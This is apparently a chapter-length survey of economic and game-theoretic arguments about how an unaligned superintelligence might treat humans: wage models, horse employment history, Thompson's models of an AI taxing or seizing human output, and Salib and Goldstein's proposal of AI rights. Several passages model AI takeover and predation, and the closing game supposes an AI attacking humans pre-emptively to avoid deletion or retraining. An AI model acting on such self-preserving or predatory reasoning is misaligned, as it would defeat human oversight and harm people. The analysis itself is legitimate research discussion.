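Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses ants to question how humans behave. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes a March 2024 interview in which he says that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". It also quotes his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, in which he said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that giving it such reasons might take decades.

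Zeng said more about ants in a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, which Yenching Academy, the host, summarized in *Zeng Yi*. When he asked chatbots about humans and ants, they usually listed ways to use ants, such as in medicine, animal feed or jam. He took this as a sign that we habitually divide the world into users and things to use. He admires the order of ant society. He asked his listeners whether they had ever thought of protecting ants, even as they worried about what a superintelligence might do to them.

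Grace defends humans by arguing that they would have something to offer. Zeng objects to lists like the one in her appendix because they make a creature's treatment depend on what it offers. If we think it acceptable to disregard ants because they do nothing for us, we can hardly call it unjust when a machine disregards us for the same reason.

Zeng's challenge doesn't help much in predicting what a superintelligence would do. An unaligned one would not care whether humans had been consistent, and would have no more reason to punish our treatment of ants than to imitate it. AI systems could pick up human attitudes from the writing they learn from, but the chatbots' answers are weak evidence of that because they depend so much on the wording of the question. The challenge works better against people who believe that a superintelligence ought to respect them even if it has no use for them.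 They need a reason why it should, and the obvious ones, such as that humans can suffer, also apply to many weaker animals. Nobody knows whether ants can suffer, so that reason may not apply to them.

A machine that fully accepted the point might not favour humans. Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million for each person. If an ant mattered even a millionth as much as a human, ants together would matter more than humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares described a similar outcome in their paradise for nematodes.

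Zeng is hopeful because people are building the machines. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) discuss Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They answer that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas humans have the opportunity and the duty to shape a superintelligence. Ants have no effective way to shape human behaviour either. The difference is real, but it lasts only as long as people can still change the machines.

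They want humans to keep the final decision and AI to have a sense of self and empathy, so that it cares about people without constant correction. They base this on how morality grew among mammals, beginning with care for offspring and gradually extending to mates, kin and larger groups. But humans are a product of that history, and their empathy rarely extends to ants. A machine with the same kind of empathy might feel it for other machines and still hardly notice us.

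Zeng also thinks that people will have to change. In his slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he calls for "beneficial human" as well as beneficial AI, and warns that human minds evolve much more slowly than machines that can redesign themselves. He doesn't specify which values people should give up. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues for slowing down, because a superintelligence that people hope will be "super-altruistic" might turn out "super-malevolent". The ant comparison suggests that it might instead be indifferent to people, as most people are to ants.

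### How wide a gap ends exchange

The survival of ants shows that a vastly more powerful species can neglect a weaker one rather than exterminate it. But ants aren't evidence of how large a difference in power ends useful exchange, because people and ants never exchanged much. Animals that people have cooperated with are better evidence on that question.

In northern Mozambique, honey hunters call to a small bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests that it can't easily open itself. The hunters smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the bird eats the leftover wax. Nobody trains or owns the birds. They are much less intelligent than the hunters, but they know where the nests are.

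In parts of Africa, the partnership has largely died out because people now buy sugar or keep their own bees, which is easier. The people there had not become more intelligent than the hunters of Mozambique, and the birds could still find nests. If humans and a superintelligence ever trade, the trade could end the same way, and we could not predict when from the size of the gap in intelligence between them.

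## Whether worse workers can still earn a living

People who expect humans to go on working beside far better machines usually appeal to *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would have to. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if it makes everything less efficiently than its neighbour. The idea gives good reason to doubt that people become useless as soon as machines surpass them, but much less reason to think they could live on what they earned.

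### One repair for five designs

Suppose that in an hour an AI copy can make 100 designs or 20 repairs, while a human can make only one of either. The AI gives up five designs for each repair it makes, but the human gives up only one. The human should therefore do repairs and trade them for designs. If one repair trades for three designs, the human gets three designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a repair for three designs instead of five. Both gain at any rate between one and five designs per repair.

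But anyone with enough chips can run another copy of the AI. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and can do 20 repairs or 100 designs in that time. Competition between the owners of many copies then pushes the price of a repair down to 5 cents and the price of a design down to 1 cent. A human who does one repair an hour earns 5 cents an hour, or $3 for a sixty-hour week. That is about the World Bank's extreme poverty line for one person for one day.

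The human still receives all the gains from trade, because a repair still buys five designs, but five designs are now worth only 5 cents. Whether anyone could live on that depends on the price of food. If machines made food as cheap as designs, 5 cents might buy plenty. But growing food takes land and energy, which the copies may also need, so food could stay expensive or get more expensive.

More generally, an hour of human work is worth at most the AI time it saves. Let *p* be the price of an hour of AI time, and *f* the fraction of a copy's output that a human can manage in the job where that fraction is highest. The competitive wage is then

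*w* = *f* × *p*,

which in the example is 1/20 of $1. Anyone who can do something useful has an *f* above zero, so there are always some gains from trade. But nothing keeps *f* × *p* above the cost of staying alive. In the inequality set out earlier, *b*, what humans contribute, can be positive and still be smaller than *c*, their upkeep. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to an optimistic essay by David Oks, similarly points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

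### Whether computing power stays scarce

If an hour of AI time cost $1,000 instead of $1, the same slow repairer would earn $50 an hour. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks the price might stay high enough for most people to keep well-paid jobs. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything, but argues that the computing power it runs on, or *compute*, will always be limited. Its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, who can work without it.

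Smith compares this to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because his time is worth more when he spends it on deals. In another example, a unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Nobody will sell it to a patient for less than $2,000, so the patient sees the human doctor.

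The human doctor's job depends on that $2,000. If new chips brought the price of a unit below $800, the patient would do better with the AI even if the human worked for nothing. A slow repairer can still compete by charging less per hour, but a less accurate doctor can't always do the same, because getting four more diagnoses may not correct a bad one.

Some readers expect compute to become very cheap. Smith replies that abundant AI would also make society richer. Richer people would want more from AI, which would raise the value of its best uses. But they would also have more chips, and the price of compute depends on whether demand grows faster than supply.

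Compute for the strongest models is scarce now. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Economic impact of AI*, in October 2026, that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, but even 171 million agents would work only as many hours as about 720 million people working full time, and the world has about 3.6 billion workers. However, an agent may get much more done in an hour than a person, and the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that costs $200 today would cost about 9 cents in three years.

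Smith's argument also requires that AI and people not compete for the same resource. Only AI needs compute, but both need energy. If AI's owners could turn more energy directly into more compute, he writes, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He doubts this will happen soon, because chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, even though energy prices have changed little. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and recommended laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

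### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance that they will do so by 2125. By *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, he means a technology that can replace human workers in every task. He calls the probabilities guesses, but he bases them on a standard formula for an economy's output:

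*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *L* is labour, which includes AGI workers, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *s* while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *s*⁻ᶜ. A millionfold increase in labour and capital therefore cuts the wage to a quarter of its original level if *c* is 0.1, and to about a sixtieth if *c* is 0.3.

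Better technology can make up for this, and in the milder case a fourfold improvement would be enough. Barnett thinks AGI may speed up innovation so much that wages hold steady or rise for many years. But he argues that innovation must eventually slow down. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

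In an economy without AGI, if wages fall below subsistence, workers starve, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. With AGI, new copies of the AGI could replace the workers who died, so wages could fall to whatever it costs to run a copy. Barnett expects that to be less than it costs to feed a person, partly because people tire and lose concentration.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that people could lose their livelihoods if AI outbids them for energy and land. Smith expects the difficulty of making chips to prevent this, and governments to step in if it doesn't. Barnett considers a more distant future, when innovation has slowed and only natural resources are scarce. His argument is more convincing for that future than for the next twenty years, and the probabilities he gives are consistent with this.

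### Taking the land instead

The arguments so far assume that the machines or their owners pay for what they use. In the 2024 essay that compares Earth's sunlight to $77, Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's theorem assumes everybody's labour will continue to exist. The theorem shows that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger party does better by trading than by killing the weaker one and taking its land.

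He adds that even a willing buyer may have a better option. Bernard Arnault would pay you $77 for an Oreo only if he wanted one that much and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, a superintelligence would trade Earth's sunlight for human work only if it couldn't get more from using the sunlight itself.

A rough calculation suggests that land could produce much more by powering AI than by feeding people. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and a solar farm of that size would deliver about 20 kilowatts on average. If an AI copy used 1 kilowatt, the land that feeds one human could run twenty copies. At the rates in the example, they would make 400 repairs an hour, compared with the human's one. One reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok's defence of human labour, concluded that people would then have a comparative advantage only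 in theory, because the resources that kept them alive would produce more if used to run AI.

Trade and theft can also go together. European colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale, and took their land as well.

Yudkowsky is right about what the theorem assumes, but taking the land would still use resources, including *r*, the resources needed to remove people. As Thompson argues, a superintelligence might get more by leaving people in place and taking part of what they produce.

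### A race between automation and capital

Economists' models of AGI mostly leave out theft and focus on what competitive markets would pay. One of the best known, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), divides all work into small, unchanging tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine would need to do them. Either machines or people can do tasks up to a threshold of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement one another, much as a restaurant that buys more ovens still needs waiters.

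In this model, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Early on, machines make the automated tasks plentiful, so the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. Later, everyone crowds into the few tasks that remain, and human labour stops being scarce. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour in comparable units. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, the limit is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, but soon afterwards they fall by about 85 per cent.

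The limit rises if people build more machines, because human labour then becomes scarcer relative to capital. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
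| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital that does the same work. With the model's starting values, this is about 36 per cent of the original wage. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year while the wage stays constant, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. A pay cut of almost two-thirds would be terrible for most people, but in a rich country they might still be able to buy food.

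Other assumptions change the results considerably. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after the collapse. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as priest or judge, for humans. A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, but the economy would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had.

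Korinek and Suh leave out upkeep, so nobody in the model can starve. They also assume a single representative household that owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When its wages collapse, its investments more than make up the loss. In reality, many people who depend on wages own hardly any capital.

### Worth the compute they save

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks where wages would end up in the long run. He assumes that machines can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and that people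 may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

If machines left energy production to people, the rest of the economy would soon outgrow its energy supply, because the number of people is fixed. Ricardo's theory might lead one to expect machines to leave some bottleneck work to people, but Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. The AI copies did the same with designs and repairs.

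If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute that would replace all human workers, and *A* is the output that a unit of compute produces. Each worker earns *A* times the compute that would replace them. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them. Wages therefore stop growing even though the economy doesn't. The value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, whereas Smith expects it to rise without limit.

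Labour's share of output is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy could one day perform 10⁵⁴. At that point, eight billion people would receive less than one part in 10²⁶ of total income.

Yet Restrepo also proves that wages as a whole would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before, total output could not rise, because a competitive economy already makes the best use of everyone. The group must therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as it would produce in the zone. Individual workers could still lose a great deal. If know-how rather than compute limits automation, people with scarce skills take a sudden pay cut when machines learn the last task that required those skills.

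The proof assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need farmland and energy, and its members would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo recognizes this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages and scarce resources such as land would be higher than before. But that total includes landowners' income, so a worker without land could still fall below subsistence, as Barnett fears.

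Restrepo's title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. If half of us stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes it would barely change. People there still have some use, because each of them saves a little compute. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect this with the debate about trading with ants. They suggest that Restrepo's paper expresses mathematically the argument that an AGI might trade with much weaker creatures because its own time has other uses.

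But the model describes an economy that produces what people value. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would have no use for good hospitality, and would pay for human work only if it helped make paperclips. The model also gives no dates, and it assumes that everyone respects everyone else's property.

### Wages and savings before full automation

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share of income is still above the level at which wages would be highest in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. More automation should therefore raise wages there even as it reduces labour's share. They also estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. These findings fit the early part of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, when automation and wages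 rise together, but they don't show how soon wages will peak.

Workers may also be useful for a while because they save. In Edhan and Hellman's (2026) model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, workers' savings pay for some of the investment in machines, so automation that reduces wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. But after "breakaway", the point at which the income from machines can pay for further automation, the process can continue without workers' money. Investors who expect this may start to rely less on workers while workers' savings are still useful.

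Breakaway doesn't determine what happens to wages. More machine labour lowers human income if machine and human labour are close substitutes, and raises it if they are not. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, even while the people who still have jobs earn more. An average wage calculated only from those jobs would overstate how well workers as a whole were doing.

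### What happened to working horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of working horses as a warning to human workers. Most economists have since dismissed the comparison, partly because human wages and employment did not collapse. The online essay *Learning more from horse employment history* defends the comparison by examining earlier centuries, when new technology did not harm horses' employment.

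On a canal, a horse could pull about fifty times as much as it could on a road. This made transport cheaper, and people shipped so much more that horses stayed in work, though some observers had expected canals to replace them. Railways did eliminate some horses' jobs. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses took them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

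The internal combustion engine could eventually replace horses in almost all their work. The American horse population peaked at more than 20 million in the 1910s. It had fallen 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, to roughly 3 million.

The change took decades because early tractors were heavy and clumsy. In 1915 a tractor maker told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The first general-purpose tractor that could work between rows of growing crops came out in 1924, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Today's AI is also better at some jobs than others, but that is weak evidence about how long people will keep the jobs it does badly.

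*Learning more from horse employment history* includes an example that shows why comparative advantage did not save the horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs one acre in the tractor's place, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

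Horses also became cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Their work still didn't cover their upkeep, probably because stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper to the same degree. The comparison with people is weaker, as commenters below the essay acknowledge, because AI might reduce the price of nearly everything people need, though perhaps not land.

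Yudkowsky's image of horses going to the glue factory is somewhat misleading. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only about 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The share sent to these slaughterhouses later grew but never reached half. Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor, but bred few replacements.

### What people have that horses didn't

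Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own AI companies. Barnett now emphasizes this in *Life after work* (2025), an essay with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, his co-founders at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The three expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off because they have other income. If the economy grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, an investment that kept pace would be worth 27 times as much after twenty years. That would make up for a lost wage if people had something to invest, but billions own almost nothing.

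Unlike horses, which had to depend on their owners' affection, people in many countries can also vote for taxes on machines or limits on automation, at least while governments still need their citizens.

Many people also prefer to deal with other humans. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector" may remain scarce, meaning work that customers value partly because a person does it. Horses have kept a few jobs of this kind, such as racing and giving pony rides. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He may be right about medicine, but his objection may apply less to a friend's concert, which people attend partly because their friend is performing.

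A preference for human service can't support people by itself, though. Singers and hairdressers can pay one another, but they all need food and power. If machines control the farms and power stations, someone in the human economy needs income from land, capital or taxes to buy food and power from them. An unaligned superintelligence would not buy human services, since it would have no particular liking for human company. Smith's reassurance also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day demand to own itself. If it did own itself, people's shares in it would be worth only what it chose to pay on them.

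## Henry Thompson: why a selfish superintelligence might tax humans

Thompson, who teaches economics at the University of Mississippi, asks what a superintelligence would do if it could ignore property rights and take what it wanted. He compares it to Vikings and feudal lords, who could rob much weaker people. Lords often did better by leaving their peasants enough to go on farming, and he argues that a superintelligence would usually have the same reason not to take everything from humans.

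Thompson grants much of the pessimists' case. His superintelligence is unaligned and seeks resources, and in his three main models no government can punish it. It makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it. In a preliminary case where a government can punish theft, the machine buys, because buying is then the better way to get zinc. Thompson next removes the government's power to punish, then people's ability to leave, and finally the machine's stake in the future.

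### Several rulers and people who can leave

In the first model, several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory, and humans can move between territories. Each superintelligence can steal all the local zinc, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. If it steals everything, some people move to a rival that takes less, and their capacity to produce goes with them.

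Let *S* be what the machine gets from a full theft, *T* what it gets each year from skimming, and *L* the smaller amount it can take each year after people have left. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. If *δ* is 0.9, ten tonnes of zinc next year are worth as much to the machine as nine tonnes now. Skimming forever is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δL* / (1 − *δ*). The machine therefore skims if

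*δ*(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is what the superintelligence gains this year by stealing instead of skimming. The left side is the discounted fall in what it can steal once people have gone. It never buys zinc, because skimming always brings in more.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which rulers attract people by robbing them less. It works only if some rival takes less and people can reach it. The rulers might also agree to stop competing. Russian landowners used to lure away each other's peasants, until the law code of 1649 bound peasants to their estates and let owners reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. Superintelligences would probably reach such an agreement more easily than the landowners did.

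### One ruler with a lasting stake

In the second model, a single superintelligence rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an *encompassing interest*, a ruler's stake in the output of its subjects, which gives the ruler a reason to tax them rather than destroy them. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. He taxed people heavily, but they apparently preferred him to roving bandits, who had no reason to care about the next year's harvest.

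The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, except that *T* is now the yearly tax. If the superintelligence takes everything, its later takings fall to *L* because people see little point in producing more.

An example with invented numbers shows when a selfish superintelligence would gain more from taxing people than from seizing everything. Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year untaxed, and that output falls in proportion to the tax rate. A 50% tax reduces output to 50 tonnes and raises 25, the most any rate can raise. Seizing everything without warning brings in 100 tonnes in the first year and 5 tonnes a year after that. The table gives each policy's present value in tonnes.

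| *δ* | Tax every year | Seize everything | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 105 | Seize |
| 0.7 | 83 | 112 | Seize |
| 0.79 | 119 | 119 | About equal |
| 0.9 | 250 | 145 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 595 | Tax |

The flip comes at (100 − 25) / (100 − 5), or about 0.79.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be well above any such threshold because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. Some researchers want to build AI that cares only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because if such a system gained power anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

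A long life doesn't guarantee patience in this sense, though. If the machine can double its factories every year, a tonne of zinc put into factories today is worth two tonnes next year. A tonne that arrives next year is then worth half as much as a tonne now, however long the machine expects to live. That makes *δ* 0.5, and at that value the machine seizes everything. At 18 per cent growth, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, *δ* would be about 0.85 and the machine would tax. Insecurity also lowers *δ*. A ruler with a one-in-four chance each year of losing its subjects to a rival has a *δ* of at most 0.75.

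Some rulers have learned this lesson only after harming their subjects. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, recalls that the Bolsheviks requisitioned farm produce from Russian peasants between 1918 and 1921, and that the economy collapsed. In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind, in line with the model, but by then a famine had begun that killed about five million people. A superintelligence would presumably calculate better, but it would be calculating its own gain rather than that of humans.

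The superintelligence might also choose to limit its own power. Thompson suggests that a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share could encourage people to produce more, because they would expect to keep the rest. Nobody could enforce such a promise, so the superintelligence would keep it only as long as it benefited from doing so.

### Using the land without people

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to replace humans, but the ruler in the model cannot replace its subjects. After a seizure, people stay where they are and produce a little. If machines could produce *R* tonnes a year on the same land, *R* would replace *L* in the condition, and taxing could never be better than seizing once *R* was larger than *T*.

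A more patient ruler is then more likely to get rid of its human subjects. Suppose machines could produce 40 tonnes a year where taxed humans yield 25, but removing the humans and building the machines used up 500 tonnes. At a *δ* of 0.9, taxing is worth 250 tonnes and replacement loses 40. At 0.99, taxing is worth 2,500 tonnes and replacement is worth 3,560, because the ruler puts more value on the extra 15 tonnes it would get in future years.

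In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why human output should be worth anything to such a machine. He argues that the machine could use its processing power to design nanomachines while humans made the zinc. This may keep the value of human output above zero, but a ruler can tax only what people produce beyond their upkeep. If a miner produces three tonnes of zinc a year and needs food and power worth four tonnes, a ruler who provides that upkeep makes a loss even with a tax of 100 per cent.

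If people produce nothing the machine values, *T* and *L* are both zero. The condition becomes *δS* ≥ *S*, which is false for every *δ* below 1 as long as people own anything worth taking, so the machine takes what they have, however patient it is. Chen Tianqiao describes this case, and the paupers in Liu Cixin's "The Wages of Humanity" are in much the same position.

Thompson concludes that full predation requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail at once. But exit and patience protect only people who produce something worth taking, so both would fail if people became useless. He briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might do people enormous harm as a side effect of its projects. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way if the harm were greater. But they could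 not pay a superintelligence that wanted nothing they had, however hard they tried.

Even people who produced a surplus might not live well. Thompson extends his reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. This is close to the livestock comparison, because farmers also pay for vets. But farmers decide how many animals to keep, and they cull the ones that stop producing. A ruler interested only in total output would have no direct reason to feed people who are too old or ill to work. Unlike livestock, though, people might work harder if their parents were looked after, so the ruler might feed them anyway.

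### Payment in advance

In Thompson's third model, the superintelligence has no lasting stake in humans and only one chance to take from them, perhaps because many rivals have equally shaky claims to them. He adapts the model from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Producers there faced armed traders strong enough to rob them, so they kept very little on hand, and the traders gained more by paying in advance for goods than by robbing them.

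1. Humans decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves.
2. If they produce a surplus, the superintelligence steals it, because stealing brings in more than trading.
3. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is hardly anything to steal. The superintelligence can ignore them, or it can pay now for zinc they will produce later.
4. If they take the payment and don't deliver, it seizes the little they have. They therefore deliver.

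Let *E* be what the machine gains from buying zinc, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* its discount for having to wait. It pays in advance if

*βE* ≥ *I*.

For example, if zinc is worth 10 to the superintelligence and its next-best project is worth 6, it trades when *β* is at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence.

Unlike a strike, the scheme does not depend on solidarity, because anyone who breaks ranks and produces a surplus loses it. But it assumes that the superintelligence can steal only zinc. In practice, the superintelligence could also take the mines, take back its payment once it had the zinc, or threaten to kill people who refused to dig. Thompson allows for forced labour when he discusses slavery, but in this model people are free to stop working. If the superintelligence wanted the land itself, people could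 not withhold it by producing less.

### Law among many machines

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a protection that might work even for people who produced nothing. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among advanced robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care much more about whether the locals respect their property than whether the locals share their values. Hanson thinks humans could likewise live off their property for a long time if robots used the same law with humans as they used among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that enforcing contracts in which older generations pay younger ones for loyalty would be easier and safer than proving that an AI and all its successors will have benign values.

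*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why powerful machines might go along with this even if they had no compassion. It treats law as a commitment by a large majority to side with the victim whenever a smaller group attacks someone. A machine that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit a majority, and any machine it approached might report it. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, so the robbers would have to worry about being the next victims.

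Assadi illustrates the point with Alaska. He estimates its wealth, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, and Alaska could not defend itself. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. Zhang Xiaoyu's civilization contract also relies on precedent, but in it the strong fear successors that don't exist yet, while in Assadi's argument they fear one another and can retaliate.

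In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from his hen, you wouldn't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. AIs might not need precedents to judge one another, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, which humans could not do. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and argue that this arrangement would not last, though nobody could say exactly when it would end.

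The hen is an imperfect comparison because hens have never owned anything under human law, whereas AIs would join an economy in which humans already owned nearly everything and were parties to most contracts. Still, history gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees off land that treaties had guaranteed them, and white Americans kept trusting their own title deeds. Assadi replies that the removal made other tribes less willing to negotiate and later wars more costly. Those effects were real, but they fell far short of the general collapse of property rights that is supposed to deter the strong.

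The Cherokee case fits a warning in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* that law is weakest where an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Robbing the victims then looks like a special case, and the robbers have less reason to fear being robbed next. The essay therefore favours having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one law.

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI that overtook everyone else, or AIs that coordinated almost perfectly. In January 2026 he put the chance that AI would improve its own software in an explosive feedback loop, the route usually proposed to a single dominant AI, at 5 to 10 per cent. He also discusses Tasmania, where British settlers suddenly met a people with much less advanced technology and no central authority to negotiate with, and took everything. He expects AIs to be less dangerous if they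 enter the economy gradually, while they still have reasons to deal with people.

### Contracts in place of war

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to use that early period. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They begin with a game between humans and a misaligned AI that has no rights. For humans, "attacking" includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

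| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law puts us in this position. An AI is its company's property, and the company has a strong reason to delete or retrain a system that pursues its own goals. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

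A simple promise not to delete the AI would be fragile. Suppose humans keep exploiting the AI but guarantee it some minimum. The AI obeys only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Exploitation must therefore yield more than 4,000 to meet both conditions, so 5,000 would be enough but 3,999 would not. The AI would also doubt a promise that humans could profit by breaking.

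Both sides can gain from contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack.

This calculation ignores discounting. They say discounting would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount between trades is very small. An endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*), where *δ* is now the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994, and at 0.99 it is only 300. With one trade a day, the yearly discount factor would have to be above about 0.8, and with thousands of trades a day it could be far lower. The scheme therefore depends on how much trade with humans is worth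 each year compared with what the AI could seize, as in Thompson's second model.

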